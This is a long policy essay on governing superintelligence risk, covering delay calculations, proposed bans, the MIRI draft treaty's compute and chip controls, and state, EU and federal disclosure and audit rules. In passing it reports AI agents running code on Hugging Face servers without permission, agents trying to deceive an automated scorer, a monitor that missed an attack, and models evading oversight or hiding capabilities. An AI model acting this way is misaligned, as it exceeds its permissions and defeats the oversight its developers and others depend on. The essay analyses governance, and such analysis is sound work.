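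The journalist Amanda Shendruk (2026) concludes in *Stop trusting the extinction math* that the public should ignore such figures because they have no data behind them. She is right that they aren't measurements, and a figure like "10 percent" does sound more scientific than it is. But people who decide to go ahead also rely on an estimate, even if they never state it. Price points out that risk managers routinely have to work with imprecise and disputed probabilities from expert judgement.

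It is more useful to ask how wrong the estimates would have to be to change the decision. The table uses the same invented stakes as before, where never building superintelligence is worth 0. In the last two columns, people wait, then build it unless the danger has become apparent.

| Chance of disaster | Build now | Wait, danger always shows | Wait, danger shows half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
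| 0.01% | 99 | 90 | 89 |
| 0.3% | 70 | 90 | 75 |
| 5% | −405 | 85 | −165 |
| 20% | −1,920 | 70 | −930 |

Waiting is better than building at once even if the risk is only 0.3 percent, so the choice is the same whether the risk is 5 percent or 20 percent. Only someone about as confident as LeCun that the risk is negligible should build right away. If the risk is at least 5 percent and waiting would reveal the danger only half the time, people who wait and see no sign of it still shouldn't build.

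In IST's *Safety Takes a Back Seat*, a survey of national security experts, 61 percent said the risk of a catastrophe caused by AI had reached or passed the most they would accept to keep pursuing US leadership in AI. They answered before they knew of the summer's incidents.

### The objection that it is too soon

Putting off concerns about superintelligence is much harder to defend now that AI companies expect to automate their own research within a few years. In 2015 the computer scientist Andrew Ng said he didn't worry about AI turning evil for the same reason he didn't worry about overpopulation on Mars. People hadn't landed there yet, and there were plenty of problems on Earth. His remark was reasonable if superintelligence was a century away. Stuart Russell later answered that the better comparison was a plan to move the human race to Mars without thinking about what people would breathe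 when they arrived.

LeCun made a more careful version of the argument in 2026, comparing AI to jet engines. Nobody could have made jet engines safe before anyone had designed one, and engineers made them safe by improving actual engines. He is right about detailed technical standards, which legislators can't write for a design that doesn't exist. But air safety also advanced through crashes. In 1954 two Comets, the first jet airliners, broke up in the air and killed 56 people. Investigators traced the cause to metal fatigue, and manufacturers built later aircraft differently. Learning from crashes works because each crash leaves other people alive to learn from it. If the first serious failure of a superintelligence were permanent, nobody could correct the design afterward.

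Other critics think the whole scenario is fiction. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology*, Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi trace the debate back to Vinge and call it a scandal that a dream of the 1990s still shapes it. Their history is accurate, but we can't judge whether an idea is true by where it came from, and the measurements at Anthropic and OpenAI don't depend on Vinge's novels.

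In a 2018 interview, Yoshua Bengio dismissed such scenarios. Five years later, he gave a 20 percent probability that AI "turns out catastrophic". One scientist's change of mind proves little about the risk, but it shows how quickly the objection can become outdated. Governments can easily take more than five years to negotiate a treaty.

AI researchers in general are more divided. The UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* asked more than 4,000 of them an open question about their worries, and extinction was not what worried them most. Tech Brew (2025) reported that four in ten researchers in a survey opposed developing AI as quickly as possible, while 29 percent were in favour. Sandle's *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (2026) describes a newer survey in which more than half wanted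 to slow or stop frontier development. The surveys asked different people different questions, so they don't establish a trend, but a researcher can have more pressing worries than extinction and still want the leading companies to slow down.

### Errors and incumbents

Rules written before people understand a technology can stay in force long after they understand it better. Britain's Locomotive Act of 1865, written with steam engines the size of small houses in mind, required someone to walk ahead of every self-propelled vehicle on the road, at first with a red flag. The walking requirement lasted until 1896, when German and French firms were already selling cars.

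Early rules can also protect the companies that are already ahead. Suppose getting a licence for a new model costs $20 million. A company with $10 billion in revenue spends 0.2 percent of it on the licence, while a start-up with $50 million spends 40 percent. The large company may then welcome the rule. Fewer competitors could mean higher prices and more power for a handful of firms, which is one of the dangers that Bostrom and colleagues describe.

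Good drafting can reduce both problems. A legislature can make a rule expire unless renewed, and can apply it only to developers whose models are near the frontier. Companies that benefit from the rule will still lobby to renew it, and a start-up that reaches the frontier will still have to pay to comply, but governments already accept such problems when they regulate medicines and nuclear power. These problems are good reasons to write narrow rules, but they would outweigh the case for early rules only if the risk were very small.

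### What delay would cost

About 60 million people die each year. If a superintelligence could prevent even some of those deaths, delaying it would mean that more people die. Given a world population of 8 billion, we can roughly estimate how much safety the delay would have to add to make up for those deaths.

In the extreme case, a safe superintelligence would prevent every death, so delaying it by one year would mean 60 million preventable deaths. Reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point saves 80 million lives on average, so a one-year delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by at least 0.75 points. A ten-year delay, say from 2030 to 2040, would have to lower the risk by at least 7.5 points, which is impossible if the risk is only 5 percent to begin with. If a superintelligence would prevent only a tenth of deaths, the same ten-year delay would have to lower the risk by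 at least 0.75 points.

This calculation ignores future generations, and people who count them will accept much longer delays. It also assumes that the machine would be used for everyone's benefit as soon as it existed. Even so, it shows that supporters of delay must consider what is lost by waiting. They must also consider the wealth that people would go without. If the gain from superintelligence and the possible loss were both 10,000, and waiting meant losing 1,000, then at a 5 percent risk building now would be worth 9,000. Waiting would be worth only 8,500, even if it revealed the danger for certain. Whether delay is worthwhile therefore depends a good deal on how large the benefits of superintelligence would be compared with the harm of extinction.

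In five national polls in 2026, between 55 and 77 percent of American adults said that AI was moving too fast or should slow down. President Trump rejected calls for a slowdown that September because "whoever wins AI, wins", as Hendrix (2026) reports in *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*. This is a different objection to waiting, and a serious one, because the worked example has only one builder. If a rival builds superintelligence anyway, waiting no longer avoids the danger.

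### Resilience instead of restraint

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor offer an alternative to early restrictions. Their *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) argues that people should think of AI as they think of electricity or the internet, which changed a great deal, rather than as a separate species. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) take the prospect of runaway improvement more seriously. They expect capabilities to keep rising quickly and want to test claims about recursive self-improvement directly. But they think that people and organisations will change slowly, and that this will set the pace of AI's effects on society.

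Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as an example. AI may soon design drugs much faster, but a new drug still has to go through years of clinical trials. People who expect superintelligence to cure everything overlook the trials, while sceptics mention them but don't consider how they might change. Kapoor and colleagues want to find out whether trials could safely become faster.

They apply the same thinking to risk. Because they expect very capable models to remain widely available, they don't want safety to depend on keeping models away from people or on aligning every model. They favour many kinds of defence and call resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from failures, the most neglected. For example, a hospital that can treat patients while its computers are down can withstand an outage caused by a rogue AI, a human hacker or a burst pipe.

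Resilience is useful even if superintelligence never arrives. It would also have helped in July, since better ordinary security at OpenAI would probably have contained its agents. But institutions' slowness to adopt AI offers less protection against a system that can act without being adopted. OpenAI's agents ran code on Hugging Face's servers without the company's permission. Resilience also can't replace preventing harm that would leave people unable to recover.

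The two approaches overlap more than they seem to. Kapoor and colleagues accept that slowing change "can buy valuable time" and object mainly to preserving the status quo as a goal in itself. Reforming institutions takes years, so anyone who relies on it also has to start early.

### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

A 2023 editorial in *Nature* urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" when AI already poses risks. Critics who agree worry that talk of extinction draws attention away from biased algorithms, deepfakes and lost jobs, and that this suits technology companies.

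In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested part of this charge in three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five news headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about its present harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Everyone then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these outcomes were, or how much they would matter.

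The extinction headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently reduce concern about present harms. In the first experiment, they raised ratings of AI's capacity to cause such harms by 0.18 points. The main contrary result came from the second experiment, where people who read the headlines thought present harms would matter less, by 0.42 points out of ten. That result narrowly missed statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests, and it didn't reappear in the third and largest experiment. In every group, people considered present harms more likely than extinction.

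This is good evidence against the idea that the public has room for only one worry about AI. It's weaker evidence about the effect of years of coverage, because participants read a few headlines once and answered straight away. The experiments also didn't measure what legislators and research funders do. A committee that spends a month on superintelligence can't spend that month on deepfakes, and a survey of newspaper readers can't measure the effects of that choice. The conflict is smaller where one law can serve both purposes. For instance, giving inspectors access to a company's models would help them look for both racial bias and signs that a model is hiding what it can do.

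## What would a ban on superintelligence have to contain?

The most direct early rule would forbid anyone to build superintelligence. Such a ban is hard to write into law because nobody has ever seen a superintelligence. Inspectors would also need a way to find secret projects, and governments would have to decide what would justify lifting the ban. Campaigners, legislators and researchers have written drafts detailed enough to show how they would handle these problems.

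### The campaign for a ban

In October 2025, scientists and public figures signed the Statement on Superintelligence, which calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. A draft bill from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders (2026) quotes the Statement's two conditions for lifting the prohibition, which are "broad scientific consensus" that developers will proceed safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". A peer said in a House of Lords debate, recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Superintelligent AI* (2026), that about 800 prominent people and more than 100,000 others had signed by January 2026.

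The conditions imply that control is unproven but not impossible. They are also separate, so the public could still refuse a superintelligence that scientists agreed they could control. The Statement does not specify who would judge whether either condition had been met.

ControlAI, a nonprofit, campaigns among legislators for the same goal. Its *Superintelligent AI* lists more than 125 supporters in the British parliament and more than 30 in Canada's, and defines superintelligence by its power, as AI "more powerful than any individual, any company, or any nation".

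Before ControlAI's current campaign, its founder, Andrea Miotti, proposed a treaty banning any AI system whose development takes more than an agreed amount of computing (Miotti, 2023, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*). In *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, published in the magazine Persuasion, Miotti (2026) argues that no country gains from a machine that could overpower its security forces, and that inspectors could enforce a ban because advanced AI depends on very few suppliers. TSMC in Taiwan makes nearly all the most advanced AI chips, ASML in the Netherlands makes the machines that print them, and satellites can see the largest data centres. In September, Miotti (2026), in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, urged governments not to wait for another warning shot.

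Miotti compares the task to stopping the spread of nuclear weapons, which people also thought was hopeless, and notes that nobody has used a nuclear weapon in a conflict since 1945. But India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea all built nuclear weapons despite the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The world has survived those failures. If a single uncontrollable superintelligence could be fatal, a ban on superintelligence has to work much better than the treaty has.

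### The bills

Sanders and Casar published the text of the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on September 23, 2026, and it is now before the Senate as S. 5493. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reported that the bill would permanently prohibit AI that exceeds human cognitive ability or could plan and carry out humanity's destruction or disempowerment. Sanders and Casar's earlier summary also covered systems that only match human performance. Individuals who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face the "corporate death penalty", which presumably means dissolution.

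The bill would also pause the development of the most advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. In *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, Sen. Bernie Sanders' office presents this as enforcing promises by Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to stop or pause if their systems outgrow their safeguards. Several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill, but it has little chance in a Republican-controlled Congress. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, a group that wants a deal with China on AI, praised the sponsors but asked for "a more measured approach", according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

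Sanders had already introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* in the U.S. Senate in March 2026. It would halt the construction of new data centres until Congress passes a law to protect the public from AI. The Senate referred it to a committee.

In Britain, the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* explains that ControlAI drafted the bill and that bills from individual members very rarely become law. The government won't support the ban but is considering narrower national security measures, according to Figueiredo's *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (2026).

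ControlAI's draft *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* sets harsher penalties than the American bill. An individual could go to prison for life, and a company could be fined £18 million or 10 percent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. A court would have to order the system's weights, code and hardware destroyed, except for anything it needed as evidence. Building the system for a good purpose would be no defence. The ban would also apply to the state, so the government couldn't secretly build a superintelligence.

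### A draft treaty

A national ban can't stop somebody from building a superintelligence abroad. The most detailed international proposal is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which Aaron Scher and three colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published in November 2025. Many of its fifteen articles borrow from arms control treaties. If the United States and China agreed, they would lead a coalition that other countries could join.

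Under the first article, members promise not to build superintelligence or let anyone build it on their territory. They must also help, or at least not obstruct, reasonable efforts to prevent its development elsewhere. An Executive Council, which at first includes only the United States and China, makes the main decisions by consensus. A technical body sets standards and organises inspections, but either country can veto its decisions.

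**Limits on training.** The draft measures training in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations that computers carry out while they adjust a model:

| Operations used | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² | No permission needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Report in advance, get approval and accept monitoring |
| More than 10²⁴ | Prohibited |
| More than 10²³ on a model that existed before the agreement | Prohibited |

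For a run in the monitored range, a developer must show inspectors all its code and data. American and Chinese inspectors on site must both approve the run in writing, and the developer may use only methods on an approved list. The technical body can pause the run if the model shows worrying abilities. It can also allow exceptions for things like medical technology and self-driving cars.

The limits would have prevented the training of many models that companies had already built by 2025. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10²⁴. People could keep using such models but could not train them much further. Scher and colleagues set the limit low because nobody knows how much training it takes to produce a dangerous system. They point out that the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 also set limits below what its members already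 had, which forced them to scrap dozens of warships.

**Control of chips.** Anyone can copy software, but only a few factories make AI chips, so most of the draft's inspections concern hardware. The draft measures computing power in H100s, a chip from the American company Nvidia. Within 120 days, members must move every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s into a facility that inspectors can visit. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect very few households, but MIRI's *Summary* (2026) compares such a cluster to a well-funded university lab's. Owners would keep their chips and could use them remotely.

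Inspectors would also track new chips from the factory onwards. Members could normally buy chips, but countries outside the agreement could not, which would give those countries a reason to join.

A ban would need to let inspectors tell whether a data centre is training a new model or only running an old one. With the methods of 2025, training required chips to exchange data much faster than running a model did, so slow cables between the chips could prevent large training runs without stopping ordinary use. Inspectors could also install cameras, measure power use and repeat some of the declared work to check the results. If they couldn't verify what the chips were doing, the owner would have to switch the chips off.

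Future chips might report their own use, which would reduce the need for on-site inspections. An earlier study estimated that mechanisms secure enough for this would take two to five years to develop. A year later, Scher and colleagues knew of no significant progress and thought the estimate still held.

**Enforcement.** A member accused of cheating has five days to answer an inquiry. If the Council confirms a violation, it can demand more monitoring, take away hardware or call for sanctions. As a last resort, members may carry out narrow cyber or military attacks on facilities that are developing superintelligence. The Council reviews afterwards whether the attacks were necessary and proportionate.

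The weak point is the consensus rule. Inspections at short notice need the Council's approval, and the site's country must agree to the inspectors, so the United States and China could each block an inspection of their own sites. To compensate, the draft has both countries run independent checks with their own intelligence services and forbids members from interfering with these checks. But if American spies found a secret Chinese laboratory, China could veto any finding against itself, and the United States would have to rely on threats.

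### How long would a secret project take?

The limits on training and on chips are meant to work together. An H100 can do about 2 × 10¹⁵ low-precision operations a second, but real training uses only about half of that capacity. Sixteen of them therefore do about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ useful operations a second. To reach the monitored threshold they need

10²² ÷ (1.6 × 10¹⁶) ≈ 630,000 seconds, or 7.3 days.

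The prohibited level is a hundred times higher, so reaching it takes two years. The table extends the calculation to larger clusters. Its last column shows how hard Scher and colleagues think each would be to find.

| H100s | Time to 10²² | Time to 10²⁴ | Time to 10²⁶ | Could inspectors find them? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 7.3 days | 2 years | 200 years | Very difficult |
| 100 | 28 hours | 4 months | 32 years | Difficult |
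| 1,000 | 3 hours | 12 days | 3 years | Unclear |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 28 hours | 4 months | Probably |
| 100,000 | 2 minutes | 3 hours | 12 days | Yes |

The main difficulty is that inspectors might miss a cluster of 1,000 chips, which could break the limit in less than two weeks. That violation would probably not be a catastrophe by itself, since the resulting model would be far behind the best ones. The ban would protect people mainly because a dangerous model requires more computation than a hidden cluster can do. A secret project to train with 10²⁶ operations would need thousands of chips or several years, and either would give inspectors and informers a good chance to notice.

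Someone evading the ban could also spread chips across many sites. A hundred sites with 16 H100s each would cost about $50 million and reach 10²⁴ operations in a week if they worked together without losing efficiency. Ordinary internet connections are currently too slow for that. The draft also treats chips that work together as one cluster, wherever they are, and prohibits research on ways to train across many sites. But inspectors who visited one site would see only 16 chips and would have to discover that they were connected to the others.

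### Defining something that doesn't exist

Governments can ban a technology before anyone uses it, as they did in 1995 when they agreed to a protocol against laser weapons designed to cause permanent blindness. Those weapons were relatively easy to define, because engineers know whether they are designing a laser to blind people. But a company could build a superintelligence without meaning to, for example by training a model that turned out to be much more capable than it expected.

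The treaty draft defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. The British draft refers to systems that can seriously damage national security because they can defeat or bypass the government, armed forces, intelligence services and police. These definitions describe the danger better than a comparison with human intelligence does, since a machine might excel at nearly every task and still be unable to do such harm. But nobody can safely test whether a system could do it.

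Drafters avoid this problem by banning the steps that lead to superintelligence. Under the treaty, anyone who trains a model above the limits without permission is presumed to be trying to build superintelligence. Drink-driving laws work in the same way. The police measure the alcohol in a driver's blood and don't have to prove that the driver was about to crash. This sometimes punishes people who would have caused no harm, but it gives everyone a clear rule.

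The American bill relies instead on a list of abilities. It prohibits any system with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", and Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) reports that there are six such characteristics. They include the ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. Others, according to Roll Call, are the abilities to deceive people, modify the system's own functions and help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons.

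As Reason points out, the bill would make it illegal to develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one such ability. The sponsors have said that today's models can automate research and hack into computers. If they are right, their bill would outlaw the leading models that people already use, although Casar has said it would not pause all AI. Reason is a libertarian magazine hostile to new federal agencies, but this objection depends only on the bill's words and its sponsors' description of current AI. Supporters might welcome the result, though they would then have to defend a ban on existing AI, which is much harder to win votes for than a ban on a future machine.

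Casar has since proposed a "skinny bill" that would ban only recursive self-improvement. It would target the feedback loop that makes superintelligence seem close, but it would have to distinguish AI that helps researchers from AI that replaces them. The larger bill mentions recursive self-improvement once, without defining it.

ControlAI tries to draw such a line in the British draft, which would make it an offence to work intentionally on AI that carries out a substantial part of AI research with "material autonomy". An AI has this autonomy when it shapes the aims or methods of the research and no person has approved them before each important stage. OpenAI's plan for an automated AI researcher by March 2028 would probably be a crime under this definition. But an employee could get around the definition by approving each stage with a click, without checking it. For other dangerous abilities,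 such as hacking, the draft disregards human involvement that is "nominal or perfunctory", and Parliament could easily extend that test to automated research.

Another clause in the British draft could cover more AI development than it was probably meant to. If a developer's work has materially improved an AI system's ability to hack, manipulate people, obtain money or develop dangerous technology, the court must presume a substantial risk of superintelligence. Almost any model that is better at programming is also better at hacking. The prosecution would still have to show that the developer ignored the risk or went ahead when a reasonable person would have stopped, which is a vague standard for a crime that can carry a life sentence.

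### Can compute limits keep up with algorithms?

The computing operations used to train a system are easier to count than its abilities are to measure, and a developer can estimate them before training begins. But a fixed limit on computing becomes less effective over time, because improved methods produce more capable systems with the same number of operations.

The treaty draft cites an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third each year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* gives a newer estimate, that it falls to a sixth. A model that takes 10²⁶ operations today would need only 10²⁴, the treaty's limit, in about 4.2 years at the slower rate and 2.6 years at the faster one. The limit is already looser than when Scher and colleagues proposed it. After a year of progress at the faster rate, 10²⁴ operations achieve what used to take 6 × 10²⁴, and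 gpt-oss-120B used less than that.

Jared Kaplan of Anthropic published rare figures on training compute in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* in December 2026. The company used fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier. Kaplan added that public estimates for these models had typically been too high.

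This is a problem for laws with a high threshold. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill of 2025 applies to systems that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, according to Congress Docket, so it would miss most of those models. The bill lets the Secretary of Energy propose another definition, but Congress would have to approve it, and if that took a year, the definition could be out of date by a factor of six. Kaplan's figures also show that regulators can't enforce a threshold using outside estimates. They need access to the company's records, which the treaty draft would give them.

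The treaty's own limit would probably still cover leading models, since it is a hundred times lower than 10²⁶. But most of the Claude models took less compute than 10²⁶, so the margin is smaller than outsiders had thought, and the 4.2 and 2.6 years above are upper estimates for those models.

The technical body could lower the limits as methods improved, but it would then have to inspect smaller clusters too. If methods improved threefold a year, keeping the same protection would mean cutting the 16-chip allowance to about 5 chips after one year and about 2 after two years. At sixfold a year, the allowance would be less than 3 chips after one year and less than half a chip after two. An H100 has three to ten times the capacity of most home computers, according to MIRI, so inspectors would have to start checking ordinary computers after two to three years at the faster rate, or about four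 at the slower one. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could do this and think it would be wrong to try.

A single discovery could also use up the margin at once. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, cut the computing needed by a factor of about seven. A completely different kind of AI might need so little computing that the treaty would do little to stop it.

A more immediate problem is that the draft restricts training but mostly leaves people free to run the models they have. That was reasonable in August 2025, when Scher and colleagues judged that running existing AI didn't obviously bring superintelligence much closer. They warned that if an AI could substantially automate AI research, governments would also have to control its use, which would require more invasive measures. AI already does a growing share of that research, so a government that adopted the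 draft today would probably have to add those measures.

Inspectors would find that much harder than counting operations. A data centre that runs an AI for a bank looks much the same from outside as one that runs the same AI to invent better training methods. To tell them apart, a person or another AI would have to read what the AI is doing. Companies already monitor their users this way for attempts to make biological weapons, but Scher and colleagues don't know how thorough this monitoring is. There is some reason to doubt that it is thorough, because the monitor in the Mythos 5 case missed the attack.

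They admit that progress in AI could weaken their scheme, though they believe it would have been enough if governments had adopted it when it was proposed. Miotti similarly warns that within a few years the resources needed for superintelligence could become too small to monitor.

### Policing research

A ban has to stop people from finding better algorithms if those algorithms can defeat a limit on chips. The treaty draft prohibits or controls research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. It also restricts work on more efficient AI chips. Members must not fund, teach or publish prohibited research. Work on particular applications, such as diagnosing disease or discovering drugs, may continue if it doesn't make AI more capable in general.

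Scher and colleagues call restrictions on research controversial and normally a bad idea. But they argue for restricting AI research because AI improves through both computing and ideas, so new ideas could still advance it if only computing were limited.

They think it is feasible because few people can do the work. They estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. American and Chinese officials would interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Whistleblowers would have legal protection and could get asylum abroad. Governments could also pay researchers to do other work, as they did with Soviet nuclear scientists in the 1990s.

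If this applied to only a few hundred people, it would resemble what nuclear weapons scientists already accept. But about 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, and Scher and colleagues put the number with at least basic technical knowledge of AI in the millions. They concede that a few researchers with ordinary computers might develop another kind of AI unnoticed. AI agents make this worse, because someone with modest skills and a good model may be able to do work that once took an expert, in which case watching the experts would not be enough.

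The precedents are mixed. Since 1946, American law has treated certain information about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment anyone, even a private citizen, thinks of it. In 1979 the government tried to use this law to stop a magazine from printing an article on the hydrogen bomb, but it dropped the case, so the Supreme Court never decided whether the law violates freedom of speech. Scher and colleagues also cite the export rules that restricted encryption until 1996. Those rules slowed its spread, but Phil Zimmermann released the encryption program PGP in 1991, and people around the world were soon using it. A delay of a few years might be valuable for superintelligence, but one leaked method could permanently damage a treaty that depends on nobody knowing it.

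So governments probably can't police this research without intrusive surveillance, although they could limit most of the surveillance to a fairly small group at first. Scher and colleagues accept that a government could abuse the power to track researchers and centralise computing. They answer that superintelligence would be a greater threat to freedom, because an aligned one might give unrivalled power to whoever controlled it, which at present could be as few as one to ten people. This is persuasive if superintelligence is near, but if it is decades away, people would live under surveillance all that time and get little protection in return. Courts, narrow definitions and public reporting could limit abuse, but the draft leaves most of these safeguards to each country, and China's courts are not independent of its government.

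### How a ban would end

Scher and colleagues want the halt to last as long as the danger does, possibly for decades. Before lifting it, they would want researchers to have a record of solving alignment problems over several years and to agree that their methods would work on a superintelligence. They would also want strong protection against misuse, and a single development project under international monitoring. World leaders might add conditions about unemployment or the concentration of power.

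These conditions are more specific than the Statement's, but success with weaker systems may not carry over to a superintelligence. The ban would also make that success harder to demonstrate, because it would prevent researchers from training the more capable systems on which they could test their methods. The exception for safety evaluations may help a little, but somebody will eventually have to decide whether the conditions have been met with incomplete evidence.

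The draft's voting rules favour keeping the ban. Members review the agreement every three years, but it doesn't expire if they fail to renew it, and any fundamental change needs the consent of the whole Council. Either the United States or China could therefore keep the restrictions in place after the other was convinced they were unnecessary. The dissatisfied country could leave with twelve months' notice, but during that year it would have to cooperate while the others made sure it didn't keep the means to build a superintelligence. That could mean giving up many of its chips.

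MIRI suggests that governments adopt these measures in stages. The United States and China would begin by promising not to use AI to attack critical infrastructure and by tracking the chips and research in their own countries. They would then warn each other of large training runs, test inspection methods together and finally negotiate binding limits. Each step would make the next one easier. But home computers might fall under the limits within two to four years, and the whole process could take longer than that. A register of large chip clusters is the most urgent part, because chips become harder to find as more of them spread around the world. A country could start one without a treaty.

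## What rules short of a ban are proposed or in force?

Several governments already regulate the companies most likely to build a superintelligence, without forbidding them to build one. California and the European Union have laws in force, laws in New York and Illinois take effect in January 2027, and members of the US Congress have proposed three major bills. Whether such a rule would help before people lost control depends mostly on when it applies, which may be when a company trains a model, when its staff start using the model, when customers get it, or when somebody is harmed. Most of the agents in the Hugging Face incident ran on an unreleased model, so a rule that applies only on release would not have covered them.

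### Disclosure and incident reports

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers that have used more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model. Those with annual revenue above $500 million have heavier duties. They must publish a safety framework describing how they test models for catastrophic risks and what they do about the risks they find. The law counts a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. The causes it lists include a model evading its developer's control.

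The framework must also cover models that only the company's own staff use, and the company must regularly send the state a summary of its assessments of the risk from that use. The company has 15 days to report a critical safety incident. The state can fine it up to $1 million for each violation, including a breach of its own framework. But the company can change the framework at any time, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

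New York's RAISE Act is similar and takes effect on January 1, 2027. Companies will have 72 hours to report an incident, and fines for a first violation can reach $1 million, according to The Paypers. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the American Enterprise Institute think tank, compares these laws with a newer one in Illinois and finds that all three rely on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

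California's law probably did not oblige OpenAI to report the attack on Hugging Face. FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains that the state laws mostly define a critical safety incident by actual harm, such as death, injury or loss of property. The definition also covers a model that uses deception to evade its developer's controls, but the agents in July were trying to deceive an automated scorer, and nobody was hurt. Leaving out near misses is a serious weakness, because they are the warnings that people can still act on.

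The 10²⁶ threshold also weakens California's law, as it does the Hawley–Blumenthal bill. By Kaplan's figures, most of Anthropic's 2026 models fall below it, so the law doesn't treat them as frontier models.

Disclosure is useful before a loss of control. A state official might read in a quarterly summary that a company's internal models had begun to get around oversight. But the official couldn't order the company to stop using them, and would have to hope that publicity, investors or another branch of government made it stop.

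### Independent audits

Someone has to check whether companies' disclosures are true. Illinois's SB 315, which the governor signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. The audits start in 2028. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House's Super Intelligence Force, a group led by the director of national intelligence, has told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors sooner, by December 31, 2026.

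An auditor typically compares what a company did with what it promised. This could have helped at OpenAI, which left its monitors off during the tests and disregarded an alarm. An audit is less useful when the company keeps a promise that was too weak. A coalition of organisations asked Senate leaders in September for mandatory, independent audits, with standards set by the government, in a letter published by the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026).

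There may not be enough auditors. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) warned that mandatory evaluation would be only as strong as the capacity of CAISI, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It suggested that with roughly five frontier companies, government testing could be faster and more independent than testing by a new private industry.

METR's study of a single question at Anthropic took about 28 person-weeks, which gives a rough idea of the staff needed. Repeating it every quarter at five companies would take about 550 person-weeks a year, or around twelve full-time staff. Ten questions of the same difficulty would need about 120. A government can easily afford their salaries, but few people have the skills, and the companies that need auditing are competing to hire them.

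### The EU's duties on powerful models

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10²⁵ operations to train it. This threshold is a tenth of California's, so it covers more of the models that efficient training has made possible. The developer must test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, then assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure.

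The Act's preamble mentions "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". The code of practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply, requires signatories to always assess four risks: loss of control, weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. A signatory decides in advance how much of each risk is acceptable and must not proceed if a model exceeds that level. Although companies set these limits themselves, this is closer to a duty to stop than anything in the American state laws.

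The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026. It can fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and order it to restrict or withdraw a model. A company with €10 billion in turnover could be fined up to €300 million, far more than California's maximum fine for a single violation.

The Act mainly regulates models that reach the European market. Its preamble excludes a model that a company uses for purely internal processes, unless those processes are essential to a product for others or affect people's rights. A company that used its best model only internally, to do AI research, might therefore fall outside the rules when an intelligence explosion would begin. It could also choose not to sell in Europe.

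The 2026 amendment, the Digital Omnibus, took effect on July 27 and postpones the duties on "high-risk" systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review. These systems include software that screens job applicants or decides on welfare benefits. One postponed duty is to design them so that a person can oversee and stop them. The delay therefore matters more for the gradual handover of decisions to algorithms than for a sudden loss of control to a superintelligence.

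### Approval before release

Under a licensing system, a company must show that its model is safe and get permission before it acts. OpenAI advocated licences for powerful models in 2023, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, and wrote in *Governance of superintelligence* that the most powerful systems needed "strong public oversight". The US government later turned against AI regulation, then partly reversed that position. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, traces the reversal to April 2026, when Anthropic announced a model called Mythos with unprecedented hacking abilities.

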